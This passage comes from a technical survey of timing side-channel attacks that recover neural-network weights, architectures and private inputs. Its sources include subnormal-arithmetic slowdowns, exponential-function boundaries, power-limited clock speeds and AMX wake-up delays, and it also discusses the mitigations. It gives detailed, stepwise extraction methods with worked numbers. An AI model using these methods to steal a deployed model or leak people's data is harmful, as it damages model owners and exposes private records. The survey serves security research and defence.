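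Boundaries away from zero solve the problem of the unknown scale. Take a neuron with one input, a weight of 0.5 and a bias of −0.5. Its sum reaches 88.72 at an input of 178.44, and −103.97 at an input of −206.94. The attacker knows all four numbers, so

w = (88.72 + 103.97)/(178.44 + 206.94) = 0.5

and the bias follows from either boundary. With only one of the two boundaries, one unknown would remain, as with ReLU. A neuron with n inputs has n + 1 unknowns, so the attacker collects at least n + 1 boundary points, using both boundaries, and solves the resulting linear equations.

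The main test used a network that predicts insurance costs from 11 inputs. Its first layer has 100 neurons with exponential activation, and Spielman and colleagues recovered all 1,200 of the layer's weights, including biases. With 20 steps per search, or 24,000 runs plus some for calibration, the average error was 0.008, but the worst was 4.5. With 25 steps the worst error fell to 0.26, and with more steps it levelled off at about 0.15. The researchers suspect numerical problems in neurons with very small weights. Using three extra equations per neuron reduced the worst error by 28% at 25 steps.

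They also examined ReLU in the same software library, a version of Google's TensorFlow for small devices. With the default compiler settings, ReLU had no branch and did not leak. With optimization turned off, the compiler produced a branch, and positive inputs took a different number of instructions from other inputs. Whether an attacker could find the input at which a ReLU neuron switches off therefore depended on a compiler setting that developers choose for speed or size.

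Spielman and colleagues believe that precise enough timing could make similar attacks possible on ordinary cloud machines without an enclave. They did not test this, and a real attack would have to overcome noise that SGX-Step avoids.

### Why deeper layers are harder

ReLU neurons in every layer can switch on and off, and their switching points reveal a great deal about the network. *Reverse-engineering deep ReLU networks* (Rolnick and Kording, 2020) proved that it is often possible to reconstruct a deep network's architecture, weights and biases from its outputs alone, by finding the boundaries at which neurons switch. An attacker who can see precise outputs may therefore not need a side channel. Timing is more useful when the owner hides or rounds the outputs.

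An attacker directly controls only the first layer's inputs. To attack a deeper layer, they first have to recover the layer before it and then find network inputs that produce the activations they want, but such inputs don't always exist.

For example, a first layer might have two inputs and two ReLU neurons, A with the sum x₁ + x₂ − 1 and B with the sum x₁ − x₂. The attacker can test A's connection to the next layer alone by setting x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 5, which makes A's activation 4 and B's zero. To test B alone, the attacker must keep A off. If inputs cannot be negative, this limits x₁ to at most 1, so B's activation can't exceed 1 either. A neuron in the next layer that switches when B's activation crosses 7 would never switch in this test.

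The attacker can still make progress with both neurons on. Setting x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 0 makes A's activation 7 and B's 8. If the next neuron switches at that point, the attacker learns that 7 times one unknown weight plus 8 times another cancels the bias. A second switching point with different activations gives a second equation, and together they determine both weights relative to the bias. With hundreds of neurons, the attacker needs hundreds of suitable points. In a layer with 11 inputs and 100 neurons, the attacker can control the activations only through those 11 inputs.

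Errors also carry from one layer to the next. If the recovered first layer predicts an activation 1% too high, a weight the attacker derives from it comes out about 1% too low.

Maji and colleagues attacked the second layer of their two-layer network by building new timing tables for the activations that the recovered first layer could produce. Unknown scale factors do not interfere, because they are powers of two and leave mantissas unchanged. The test shows that an attacker can recover weights beyond the first layer, but only in a very small network with separate times for every operation.

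HuffDuff has a similar limit. Shrivastava and Sarangi applied it to a scaled, five-layer version of LeNet, an early image-recognition network. The effect of the image's edge was strongest in the first layer and weakened with depth, though some information still leaked.

The main obstacle to the attack on exponentials is the limited range of the activations. A sigmoid neuron's output is always between 0 and 1. If every weight in the next layer is 0.5 and the bias is zero, at least 178 such neurons must feed a neuron before its sum can reach the boundary at 88.72. Spielman and colleagues therefore conclude that dense networks may be more vulnerable. In smaller networks, the attacker has to use other boundaries of the exponential function, which lie between about −1.04 and 1.04. These are harder to find because the attacker has to scan for them before starting a search.

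The researchers tried this on a network with two inputs, a layer of four sigmoid neurons and a second layer of eight. They recovered the first layer with an average error of 0.00003. For the first neuron of the second layer, they found 35 boundary points, though they needed only five to solve for its four weights and bias. They still could not recover the values, because the boundaries near zero are symmetrical and they could not tell from the instruction counts whether a sum was positive or negative. Reversing the signs of all four weights and the bias would have produced the same counts.

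## Arithmetic that takes longer for some numbers

An attacker can't learn a neuron's scale from crossing inputs, but can learn it from a threshold away from zero, as in the attack on exponential functions. On many processors, ordinary multiplication has such a threshold at about 1.175 × 10⁻³⁸, the smallest positive number that the 32-bit floating-point format can hold at full precision. A multiplication can take more than ten times as long if its result is below this threshold.

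### Subnormal numbers

The 32-bit format stores positive numbers below this limit as subnormal numbers, which go down to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ and lose precision as they get smaller. Without subnormal numbers, the difference between two very small unequal numbers could round to zero. A program that checks that a and b are different before dividing by a − b could then still divide by zero.

Subnormal numbers rarely occur in ordinary programs, so many processors have fast circuits only for normal numbers and handle subnormal ones with microcode, a short program built into the chip. In *On Subnormal Floating Point and Abnormal Timing*, Andrysco, Kohlbrenner and colleagues (2015) describe an Intel Core i7 that multiplies two normal numbers in 4 cycles but needs over 200 if one is subnormal. Multiplication also slowed down on every processor they tested when both inputs were normal and only the product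 was subnormal.

Numerical analysts had known about these delays for decades. Andrysco and colleagues used them to attack the Firefox browser. A malicious web page could embed another site's page and apply a graphics filter to it, but could not read its pixels. The researchers made the filter multiply each pixel by the subnormal number 10⁻⁴². A black pixel counts as zero, which is fast to multiply, while a white pixel gives a slow subnormal product. They enlarged a single pixel to fill a large area, so that many slow multiplications added up to a measurable delay.

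In *On the effectiveness of mitigations against floating-point timing channels*, Kohlbrenner and Shacham (2017) used a similar method on a later version of Firefox. They read black-and-white pixels with over 99% accuracy, at about 17 milliseconds per pixel. A network's weights are much like those pixels, because both are secret numbers that the processor multiplies by numbers the attacker chooses.

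### From one weight to a layer

In 2020, Gongye and colleagues applied this to neural networks. On an Intel i7-7700, a desktop processor, they measured 10 cycles for a normal multiplication and 124 cycles when an input or the product was subnormal. Multiplications that gave exactly zero also took 10 cycles.

Suppose the weight is 0.05. The attacker submits smaller and smaller inputs, all of them normal numbers, until the multiplication suddenly takes 114 cycles longer. This happens when the input drops below 2.35 × 10⁻³⁷, so the weight's magnitude is

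1.175 × 10⁻³⁸ / 2.35 × 10⁻³⁷ = 0.05

The weight's sign does not affect the time. The method also works only for weights smaller than 1 in magnitude. With a weight of 2, the product would be subnormal only if the input were below 5.9 × 10⁻³⁹. Such an input is itself subnormal, so multiplying it by almost any weight is slow. This is not much of a restriction, since the networks that Gongye and colleagues trained or found online had weights between −0.02 and 0.02.

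The attacker sees the time of a whole layer, not of one multiplication. They therefore set all inputs but one to zero, which leaves one nonzero product per neuron. If the layer has n neurons, its running time is

T = c + 114k

where c is the time with no subnormal products and k, between 0 and n, is the number of neurons whose product is subnormal. For example, three neurons might have the weights 0.05, −0.02 and 0.01 on the input under test:

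| Input | Subnormal products | Extra cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³⁵ | None | 0 |
| 10⁻³⁶ | 0.01 | 114 |
| 4 × 10⁻³⁷ | 0.01 and −0.02 | 228 |
| 2 × 10⁻³⁷ | All three | 342 |

The attacker finds these steps by binary search. Between 2 × 10⁻³⁷ and 10⁻³⁵ the time changes by three steps, so three weights switch in that range. The first three midpoints, down to 1.4 × 10⁻³⁶, produce no subnormal products, so all three switches must lie lower. The fourth, 8.1 × 10⁻³⁷, produces one subnormal product, which separates the weight of 0.01 from the other two. The fifth, 5.1 × 10⁻³⁷, separates those two from each other. Each weight now has its own range, which the attacker keeps halving until it is as narrow as they want.

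### Rows, signs and biases

Repeating this for every input gives the magnitudes of all the layer's weights, but not which neuron each one belongs to, because each input yields an unordered list with one magnitude per neuron. The attacker uses slow additions to sort the magnitudes into rows, one for each neuron.

On the same processor, an addition also took about 114 extra cycles when its operands were small normal numbers, up to about 6 × 10⁻³³, and its result was subnormal. Suppose neuron A has weights 0.05 and −0.03 on the first two inputs, and neuron B has 0.02 and 0.04. The attacker knows the magnitudes of these weights and wants to find which second-input weight belongs to the same neuron as 0.05.

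The attacker sets the first input to 2 × 10⁻³⁵, so that its product with 0.05 is 10⁻³⁶. To test 0.03 as the partner, the attacker chooses a second input whose product with 0.03 is 9.95 × 10⁻³⁷. If the two weights belong to the same neuron, the magnitude of its sum is either 1.995 × 10⁻³⁶, which is normal, or 5 × 10⁻³⁹, which is subnormal. The attacker times the layer with the second input positive and then negative. One run is slower, so 0.03 is the right partner. The slower run has the positive input, so the two weights must have opposite signs. When the attacker tests 0.04 the same way, neither sign produces a subnormal sum in either neuron, and the times are equal.

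The attacker now knows each neuron's weights, except that all their signs may be flipped. Gongye and colleagues resolve this using the network's final output rather than timing. The attacker chooses inputs that make one neuron's sum much larger in magnitude than any plausible bias, then changes that sum without changing its sign or the other neurons' sums. If the output changes, the sum was positive; otherwise, it was negative and ReLU was turning it into zero.

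The attacker can also find the bias from the outputs, using a crossing input. They get its actual value because they already know the true size of the weights. For example, if a neuron switches off when its weighted inputs add up to −0.008, its bias is 0.008.

### Reaching the next layer

To attack the second layer, the attacker needs network inputs that give one or two first-layer activations chosen values while ReLU sets the rest to zero. Gongye and colleagues argue that such inputs exist because the attacker can solve the first layer's equations for them. This argument holds if the layer has no more neurons than inputs and the rows of its weight matrix are linearly independent. It can fail in a wider layer. For example, if a layer has one input and two neurons with weights 1 and 2 and no biases, both neurons switch on and off together, so the attacker cannot isolate either one.

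Precision is a more serious difficulty, which the researchers do not discuss. Finding a second-layer weight of 0.05 requires an activation of about 2.35 × 10⁻³⁷. If the first-layer neuron has a bias of 0.01, its weighted inputs have to cancel that bias almost perfectly. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers around 0.01 are about 10⁻⁹ apart, so when the program adds the bias last, the result is either exactly zero or at least about 10⁻⁹, and no input can produce the required activation.

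A program that starts with the bias avoids this problem, because the attacker can cancel the bias first and then add a tiny product. But this order makes it harder to sort the first layer's weights into rows. Adding 10⁻³⁶ to 0.01 gives 0.01, so the slow additions happen only after the attacker has cancelled the bias.

### The test on handwritten digits

Gongye and colleagues tested the attack on a network that classifies handwritten digits. It has 784 inputs, two layers of 50 neurons each and an output layer of 10, for a total of 42,200 weights and 110 biases. It classified 96.04% of the test images correctly. The table shows how the results varied with the width of the binary search's final range.

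| Final range of the search | Average accuracy of first-layer parameters | Test images the recovered network classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³⁷ | 83.8% | 91.93% |
| 10⁻³⁸ | 98.7% | 95.98% |
| 10⁻³⁹ | 99.8% | 96.04% |
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 99.9% | 96.04% |

The first row shows that a copy can work fairly well even if its weights are off by 16% on average. The researchers report individual parameter errors only for the first layer. The recovered network's performance is the only published evidence about the later layers, and equal accuracy on test images does not prove that every weight matches.

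The whole attack took less than an hour on the researchers' own workstation. They do not report the number of queries, but we can estimate it roughly from their algorithm. Finding the magnitudes in the first layer takes about half a million different inputs, and sorting those magnitudes into rows takes one to two million more. They timed each difference 100 times, which would bring the total to around 200 million runs.

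A client who could time only whole responses would need far more runs. If those times have a standard deviation of 10,000 cycles, detecting a gap of 114 cycles at three standard errors takes about 138,000 runs of each input. Testing two million inputs would take about nine years at a thousand runs a second.

### Removing the need for outputs

Subneural, an attack framework that Zachary Wimer developed at Arizona State University, uses the same slow multiplications but does not need the network's outputs. *Enhancing and Evaluating Neural Network Extraction Through Floating Point Timing Side Channels* (Vipat, 2023), a master's thesis at the same university, extends it. The original version tried combinations of signs and rows until one fitted the timings, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Vipat replaced much of this search with tests that use slow additions and take two inputs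 at a time.

The thesis also uses the timing of additions to find a bias. The attacker guesses the bias and chooses one input so that its product with its weight would cancel the guessed value. Two more inputs contribute small normal numbers whose sum is subnormal. If the guess is right, only these small numbers remain in the sum, and the last addition is slow. If the guess is wrong, the remaining bias is so much larger that the small numbers are lost to rounding. Finding the bias takes many guesses, and Vipat describes it as by far the slowest step.

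The extended framework recovered a single neuron's weights and bias, and the weights of a layer without biases, with errors of about 2 × 10⁻⁸ in the 32-bit format. The signs were correct relative to the first weight, whose sign the attacker has to assume. The framework could not in practice recover a layer whose neurons each have their own bias, because the attacker would have to cancel several unknown biases without knowing which weights belong together.

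Vipat obtained these timings from a software library that calculates how long each operation should take, so the simulated measurements had no noise. Vipat estimates that a real attack would have to repeat each input between 1,000 and 100,000 times. The results therefore show that running times contain enough information to determine the weights, but not that an attacker could measure those times.

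*Subnormal Number Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (2024) uses slow arithmetic to attack networks whose weights are all 1 or −1. It reports that a software-only attack reveals all the weights of one neuron and a fraction of those in the input layer. Multiplying by 1 or −1 takes equally long because neither changes a number's magnitude, but the time taken to add the products can reveal information about the weights. For example, inputs of 10⁻³⁶ and 9.95 × 10⁻³⁷ produce a subnormal sum only if their weights have opposite signs.

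### Which hardware closes the leak

These results concern general-purpose processors doing 32-bit arithmetic. Even there, a program can set two control flags that flush subnormal numbers, meaning the processor treats subnormal inputs as zero and replaces subnormal results with zero. Without the flags, an Intel i5 took 131 cycles instead of 7 to multiply subnormal numbers. With both flags on, Kohlbrenner and Shacham found no variation in its multiplication times, though some divisions and square roots still varied by a few cycles. A network's layers consist almost entirely of multiplications and additions, so the flags would stop the attack of Gongye and colleagues on such a processor.

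Intel's AMX instruction for multiplying BF16 tiles treats subnormal inputs as zero and flushes subnormal outputs to zero, whatever the processor's control flags, according to its reference page, *TDPBF16PS*. This explains why Dizani and colleagues, whose THOR attack exploits a different timing effect in AMX, found no timing difference from subnormals.

Google's TPUs also remove subnormal numbers when they convert 32-bit numbers to BF16, according to Google Cloud's *Improve your model's performance with bfloat16*. The fixed schedule of a systolic array stops the attack, because every multiplication takes one cycle. Removing subnormal inputs would not be enough on its own, since two normal inputs can still have a subnormal product.

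According to PyTorch's documentation, the matrix instructions on AMD's MI200 accelerators flush subnormal inputs and outputs in the two 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16, but not in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. IEEE 754, the general standard for floating-point arithmetic, can't be used to predict this behavior because the matrix units in recent GPUs do not follow it, as Khattak, Mikaitis and colleagues point out in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026).

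Nvidia's Tensor Cores keep subnormal numbers. *Generalized Methodology for Determining Numerical Features of Hardware Floating-Point Matrix Multipliers* (2025) found support for subnormal inputs and outputs in two of the company's consumer GPUs, as earlier work had in the A100. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) describes a test that multiplies a subnormal number by 1 and checks whether the result is zero, but this test doesn't measure how long the multiplication takes.

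A chip can support subnormal numbers without slowing down. Kohlbrenner and Shacham timed an older Nvidia GPU, the GeForce GT 430, and found that addition, subtraction and multiplication took the same time for all inputs. Only division slowed down, for example from 2.6 to 8.6 cycles. Vipat writes that GPUs with half-precision hardware are not susceptible, but reports no measurements. A Tensor Core completes many multiplications together on a regular schedule, so it is unlikely to switch to microcode for a single product. Timing Tensor Cores directly with subnormal numbers would settle the question.

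Integer arithmetic has no subnormal numbers, so a network that uses 8-bit integers for both weights and activations is safe from this attack. Storing only the weights as integers is not enough, because the products can still be subnormal if the program converts the weights back to floating point before multiplying.

Flushing could create a new leak on a chip that also skips zero activations. Take a neuron with a weight of 0.05 and no bias. Its activation is nonzero for inputs above 2.35 × 10⁻³⁷. Below that, the chip flushes the activation to zero and the next layer skips every multiplication that uses it, so the time changes at the same input as before. Nobody appears to have tried this attack, which would also require the chip to accept such small inputs.

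### Inputs from an ordinary image

An attacker also needs a way to submit a number like 2.35 × 10⁻³⁷, which an interface that accepts only 8-bit images doesn't provide. Each pixel is a whole number from 0 to 255, and programs commonly divide it by 255, which makes the smallest nonzero input about 0.0039. The product of that input and a weight is subnormal in the 32-bit format only if the weight is smaller than 3 × 10⁻³⁶. A weight that small is practically zero, so the attacker would learn nothing useful about larger weights.

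Image inputs would be more useful to an attacker in the 16-bit FP16 format, where numbers become subnormal below about 0.000061. If a weight is 0.001, the product is subnormal at a pixel value of 15 and normal at 16, so the attacker learns that the weight is between 0.00097 and 0.00104. But this requires hardware that rounds each product to FP16 and handles subnormal results slowly. According to Vipat, ordinary Intel and AMD processors do not work this way, because they convert FP16 numbers to 32 bits before multiplying.

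Text interfaces restrict the attacker even more, because a language model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers learned in training, which the user cannot set directly. The attack is therefore mainly a concern for services that accept arbitrary floating-point numbers, such as those that analyse sensor readings or financial data. Vipat notes that even on these services, thousands of queries in which all inputs but one are zero look nothing like normal use.

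## Power management and the evidence from data-centre processors

Power management can change a matrix unit's running time even when the unit takes the same number of cycles for every set of weights. A chip near its power limit lowers its clock speed, and a unit switched off to save power needs time to turn back on.

### How a power limit turns values into time

A transistor uses extra energy each time it switches between 0 and 1. Multiplying similar numbers in a row flips fewer bits than multiplying random ones, so it uses less energy. If a chip has a power limit L, uses P₀ when idle and needs a switching energy E for each cycle, its clock speed is roughly

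f = min(f_max, (L − P₀)/E)

where f_max is the chip's top speed. (Real chips also change their voltage, which makes the relation less simple.)

*Strangely, Matrix Multiplications on GPUs Run Faster When Given "Predictable" Data!* (He, 2024) reports a power limit of 330 watts and an idle power of 88 watts for an Nvidia A100, which leaves 242 watts for switching. Suppose a run takes 5 million cycles and the chip's top speed is 1.4 GHz. If processing random numbers takes 0.2 microjoules per cycle, the clock settles at 1.21 GHz and the run takes 4.13 milliseconds. If processing zeros takes 0.15 microjoules per cycle, the chip stays at its top speed and finishes in 3.57 milliseconds. If the owner caps the clock at 1.1 GHz, neither run reaches the power limit and both take 4.55 milliseconds.

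Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues (2022), in *Hertzbleed*, used this effect to steal cryptographic keys. They first made an Intel i7-9700 repeat the same instructions on a 64-bit number containing 16, 32 or 48 ones. The clock always alternated between 4.3 and 4.4 GHz, but spent more time at 4.3 GHz when the number had more ones.

The clock responds to total power use over millions of cycles, so an attacker can detect a secret bit only if it affects a great many operations. Wang and colleagues achieved this with SIKE, an encryption scheme that other researchers have since broken by unrelated means. For a specially chosen message, the program produces a zero if a key bit has a certain value, then keeps computing with zeros until it finishes. The processor uses less power, so it runs faster and responds sooner. They recovered full keys over a network from two constant-time programs, Cloudflare's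 in 36 hours and Microsoft's in 89.

### GPU speed and the numbers multiplied

Horace He found the same kind of effect while comparing two software libraries. The A100 took 4.28 milliseconds to multiply two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices of random numbers and 3.73 milliseconds for matrices of zeros (257 and 295 trillion operations a second). Capping the clock low enough removed the difference. If the GPU had been skipping zeros, it would have remained faster on them at any clock speed.

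Gregersen, Patel and Choukse (2024), in *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, used smaller matrices, 2,048 by 2,048, so that their A100 would not keep reaching its power limit. They varied the values, their order and the share of zeros. Power use changed by up to 38%, but the average time for each number format stayed the same to within about a microsecond. One such multiplication takes about 55 microseconds at the A100's peak 16-bit speed. A 13% saving, like the one in Horace He's test, would therefore have been about 7 microseconds.

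Two further measurements support the clock explanation. In a blog post, Ujeniya found that an Nvidia GPU's average clock speed was lowest for random matrices and highest for constant ones. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) reports that Tensor Core instructions on a newer GPU take the same number of cycles for random numbers as for zeros, but the GPU completes fewer operations per second with random numbers.

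*Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra et al., 2022) found that power depends less on the values themselves than on how much they change from one row or column to the next, so more zeros do not always mean less power. A checkerboard with zeros in half its entries pushed an A100 to its rated maximum power. An attacker therefore could not simply convert a running time into a number of zeros.

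In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing for a weight leak, because they changed only the weights. They timed an Nvidia B300 on one large multiplication and on a group of eight smaller ones, the kind that mixture-of-experts networks use.

| Weights | One large multiplication | Eight grouped multiplications |
|---|---|---|
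| Random, normal distribution | 24.7 ms | 31.1 ms |
| Random, uniform distribution | 25.8 ms | 31.7 ms |
| Random signs, same magnitude | 24.2 ms | 26.0 ms |
| All the same number | 24.4 ms | 20.6 ms |
| All zero | 19.4 ms | 18.9 ms |

Multiplications using weights of the same shape and format took different times, so timing on a current data-centre GPU depends on the parameter values. Skipping zeros cannot fully explain the difference, because the grouped multiplications were 34% faster when all the weights were the same number than when they were normally distributed, even though there were no zeros to skip.

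Tao and colleagues consider power and clock speed a plausible cause, but they recorded neither during this test and timed each case only five times. In a separate test, very large multiplications drove B300s to their power limit, and the median clock speed fell from 1,174 to 960 MHz.

### What total speed reveals about one weight

The large multiplication in the table uses about 134 million weights. Setting them all to zero shortens the run by 5.3 milliseconds, an average of 0.04 nanoseconds per weight, which is a small fraction of a cycle. If run times have a standard deviation of 10 microseconds, detecting this effect at three standard errors takes about 1.1 trillion runs of each input. At 25 milliseconds per run, comparing two inputs to test a single weight would take nearly 1,800 years.

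Differences between whole sets of weights are much easier to detect. An attacker might be able to tell that the owner had pruned a network heavily, for example, if they could compare its speed with that of an unpruned network on the same hardware.

To isolate a few weights, an attacker would normally set most inputs to zero. This could remove the signal, because zeros reduce power use, and below the power limit the clock speed no longer depends on the values. Wang and colleagues had a similar problem with instructions that used too little power, and solved it by running a fixed workload in the background. An attacker might do the same by sending additional requests, though these would also add noise.

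The remaining difficulty is amplifying the effect of a single weight on a network's power use. In SIKE, one key bit could turn most of the remaining calculation into zeros, whereas switching off one neuron in an ordinary network changes one activation among hundreds or thousands. Nobody appears to have found inputs that amplify a weight's effect in the way the SIKE attack amplified that of a key bit.

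### Waking a unit that is switched off

GATEBLEED, Kalyanapu and colleagues' attack on Intel's AMX unit, exploits wake-up delays instead of clock speed. A single AMX multiplication takes about 50, 600, 6,000, 9,000 or 20,000 cycles, depending on how long the unit has been idle. This pattern did not change with Turbo Boost off, and it persisted when the processor's clock was fixed.

An attacker's program on the same core waits until AMX is asleep, lets the neural network run, and times one multiplication of its own, which is fast if the network has just used AMX. The researchers tested what this reveals about three things:

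- **Expert routing.** Their mixture-of-experts network chose between an expert with 24 layers and one with 10 to 22. The attacker identified the chosen expert every time when the experts differed by at least eight layers, and 82% of the time when they differed by four. With a difference of two layers, accuracy was 46%, no better than guessing. Many mixture-of-experts networks use experts of equal size, which would make this attack much harder.
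- **Early exits.** In a six-layer image classifier, the early-exit path and the full path took about the same total time, so response time alone was of no use. By timing AMX, the attacker identified the path correctly in 99.72% of cases.
- **Training data.** Networks tend to be more confident about examples from their training data, so they exit early more often on them. For a 24-layer language network with an exit after layer 12, the attacker was right 81% of the time about whether an example was in the training data.

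All three results concern a network's decisions or training data rather than its weights, because the wake-up delay depends on when the unit was last active, not on the numbers it multiplies.

GATEBLEED could also expose weights in a different way. Spectre is a processor flaw that can let an attacker make a program briefly use data from memory that it should not access. Kalyanapu and colleagues used AMX's wake-up delay to send such data over a network at one bit every 15 seconds. An attacker could in principle read weights this way, since they are also stored in memory, but only if the server runs code that is vulnerable to Spectre. At that rate, reading a layer of 65,536 8-bit weights would take about three months, and reading a model with 7 billion would take over 26,000 years. Because the method would work equally well for any secret in memory, it would not be a leak through parameter-dependent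 timing.

### Private facts from response times

In FeatureBleed, Asher and colleagues' attack on private facts, the attacker first times queries about people whose private facts they already know. The attacker then trains a classifier on those times, the labels the service returned and other known information about each person, and applies it to the target.

The researchers tested the attack on Intel's AMX unit, on AVX (Intel's ordinary instructions for processing several numbers at once) and on an Nvidia A100. With hospital records, the classifier chose among ten surgical procedures and was right 60.98% of the time on AVX, 61.06% on AMX and 70.3% on the A100, compared with 10% for random guessing. On the A100, its average accuracy was 45.24% for five categories of marital status and 25.09% for 11 categories of medical scan.

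Asher and colleagues compare their results with random guessing rather than with a classifier that has the same labels and background information but no times, so these figures do not show how much the timing contributed. Accuracy was highest for Caesarean sections (98.98%) and prostate operations (97.77%), which an attacker who knew a patient's sex could tell apart without any timing data.

FeatureBleed, like GATEBLEED, gives the attacker data rather than weights. It is still relevant to weight theft because Asher and colleagues attribute the leak to zero-skipping. If an A100 skipped zero activations, an attacker could look for the inputs at which individual neurons switch off.

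### Whether the A100 skips zeros

Nvidia documents zero-skipping on the A100 for its two-in-four sparse format. A program has to put one matrix, normally the weights, in this format and use a separate sparse instruction. Sun, Stuijk and Corporaal (2022) measured the sparse and ordinary instructions on Nvidia hardware and found that the sparse one processes more numbers in the same time. FeatureBleed concerns zeros at irregular positions among the activations. The instruction that Asher and colleagues name is the ordinary one, for which Nvidia documents no skipping.

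An undocumented feature that saves time on zeros is possible, but the A100 measurements by Horace He and by Gregersen and colleagues make it very unlikely. Both included zeros in ordinary matrix multiplications, and neither found a time saving when power was not limiting the clock speed.

Asher and colleagues write that the leak persists with the clock locked, but to support this they present measurements of AMX's energy use, not the A100's running time. They also report that the values being multiplied change the A100's running time by 10,000 cycles on average, but do not say how many multiplications this covers.

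Skipping multiplications by zero could hardly produce a gap that large in a network of this size. The largest fully connected network in the study had about a million weights, and two of the surgical procedures differed by 4% in their share of zeros, so skipping would save about 42,000 more multiplications for one than for the other. At full speed, the A100 does more than 100,000 multiplications per cycle. Even a program that used only 1% of this capacity would save only about 40 cycles.

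The power limit is not a convincing explanation for FeatureBleed either, because a network this small would probably not keep an A100 busy enough to reach it. The timing difference might come from the surrounding software or from how the researchers measured it. Asher and colleagues report that Nvidia confirmed their findings and attributed the risk to performance optimizations in its products. This is evidence that the timing difference exists, but it does not establish the cause. The similar accuracy on AVX and AMX suggests that the leak does not depend on a special circuit in one accelerator.

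### From decisions and activations to weights

A network's decisions and activations depend on its weights, so observing them could in principle reveal something about the weights. Take a router that gives each of two experts a score and chooses the higher one. At the input where the choice changes, the scores are equal:

(w_A − w_B) · x + (b_A − b_B) = 0

where x is the list of inputs, w_A and w_B are the lists of weights for the two experts, and b_A and b_B are the biases. This has the same form as the equation for a neuron's crossing input. An attacker who could set the router's inputs and see its choices could find the differences between the two sets of weights, up to an unknown scale.

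This would reveal only a tiny part of the network. A simple router with 256 inputs and two experts has 512 weights, not counting biases, while the larger expert in the GATEBLEED test has about 9 million. Also, the router in a language model receives activations, which a user cannot set directly.

FeatureBleed suggests a way to recover more of the weights. Suppose a network has four layers of 512 neurons, and a 4% difference in zero activations (about 82 neurons) changes the running time by 20,000 cycles. If each neuron contributed equally, switching one off would change the time by about 244 cycles. With a timing spread of 10,000 cycles, detecting this would take about 30,000 runs of each input, which is practical if the service is fast. The attacker would still have to work out which neuron had switched.

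This calculation assumes that the running time rises steadily with the number of nonzero activations. That would be reasonable on a chip that skips zeros, but there is little reason to expect it on an A100. A simple test would be to change an input to a network with known weights until one neuron switches on or off, and check whether the running time changes at the same point. Neither GATEBLEED nor FeatureBleed reports such a test.

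### Published attacks on data-centre chips

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published attack that recovers weight values from a GPU, TPU or other data-centre chip through timing alone. THOR comes closest, but it identified only which weights were zero in a one-layer network on AMX.

Other power-management attacks obtain different information. *DeepTheft* (2023) describes an unprivileged program that records an Intel or AMD processor's clock speed while a network runs on the same machine. The attack identified the network's architecture with about 99% accuracy but did not recover the weights. In *Hot Pixels*, Taneja and colleagues (2023) used changes in GPU speed to steal pixels from web pages. The Hertzbleed researchers' website, *Hertzbleed Attack*, describes a similar attack on Google's Chrome browser.

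Researchers who want weights from a GPU usually measure its physical signals instead of timing. *Kraken*, for example, uses electromagnetic emissions. Full extraction is difficult even with such measurements. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), which studies power analysis, explains that an attacker needs variation in the data to tell one candidate weight from another, and that the data tend to vary less in deeper layers. Inputs that resemble the network's normal data produce more variation in those layers than random inputs do. A client who sees only the total time has much less information.

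## From timing measurements to a stolen model

To build a working copy of a network after timing its runs, an attacker must still learn the architecture, recover the weights one layer at a time, make the recovered layers fit together, and usually train the copy on the original's outputs to correct the remaining errors. The precision each step requires depends on the kind of copy the attacker wants.

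### Exact, equivalent and similar copies

An exact copy has the same architecture and weights as the original. *SNIFF* (2020), a paper on attacks that cause hardware faults, notes that for many types of network, nobody can make an exact copy from queries alone. Different weights can produce identical outputs. For example, reordering a layer's neurons doesn't change the network's outputs if the next layer's weights are reordered to match. A layer of 256 neurons has about 10⁵⁰⁷ possible orders.

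*Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) describes a further ambiguity for attackers who see only the predicted class. The last layer gives each class a score, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which one is highest.

A functionally equivalent copy gives the same output as the original for every possible input, as *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) defines it. For a thief, this is as good as an exact copy. Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024), in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, use a looser version that tolerates small differences. If f is the original and g the copy, they require

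Pr[|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

so the outputs may differ by at most ε, except on a share δ of the inputs.

Many attackers would settle for an imperfect copy of the model. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the copy and the original give the same answer, right or wrong. Accuracy is the share on which the copy is right. If the original misclassifies 10 of 100 test images, a copy that misclassifies 10 different ones is just as accurate but agrees with the original on only 80. A company that wants to sell a rival service needs accuracy, while an attacker who wants to predict the original's mistakes needs fidelity.

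Training alone rarely produces perfect fidelity, because two training runs on the same data usually end with different weights. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the attacker had all of the original model's training data and settings, but the best copy agreed with the original on only 93.4% of inputs.

### Learning the architecture

Duddu and colleagues inferred a network's depth from its total running time. They first timed 100 networks of their own and fitted a statistical model to the results. Running time alone does not determine depth. In their measurements, one 16-layer network took 0.60 seconds, while a 19-layer network with slightly fewer weights took 0.55. Their best model was typically off by about two layers. For three test networks with 9, 11 and 13 layers, it predicted 8.8, 10.15 and 12.8. The researchers rounded up, which gave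 the right answer each time, but rounding to the nearest whole number would have given 10 instead of 11 for the second network.

They also ran the test networks on their own server and read a processor counter that excludes other programs, which a remote client could not do. The substitutes they then trained had different architectures from the original networks. The first had 73% more weights than its original, so the result is at best a network of similar accuracy.

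In *Time to Leak*, Won and colleagues tried to identify which of several known networks was running on an Intel Neural Compute Stick, a small accelerator attached to a Raspberry Pi computer. According to *AI Attacks AI* (Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay, 2025), the attacker compares the running time with times recorded for networks from two published families, VGG and ResNet. In this cross-device attack, the attacker can record those times on one device and use them against another. The attack cannot identify an architecture for which no times were recorded.

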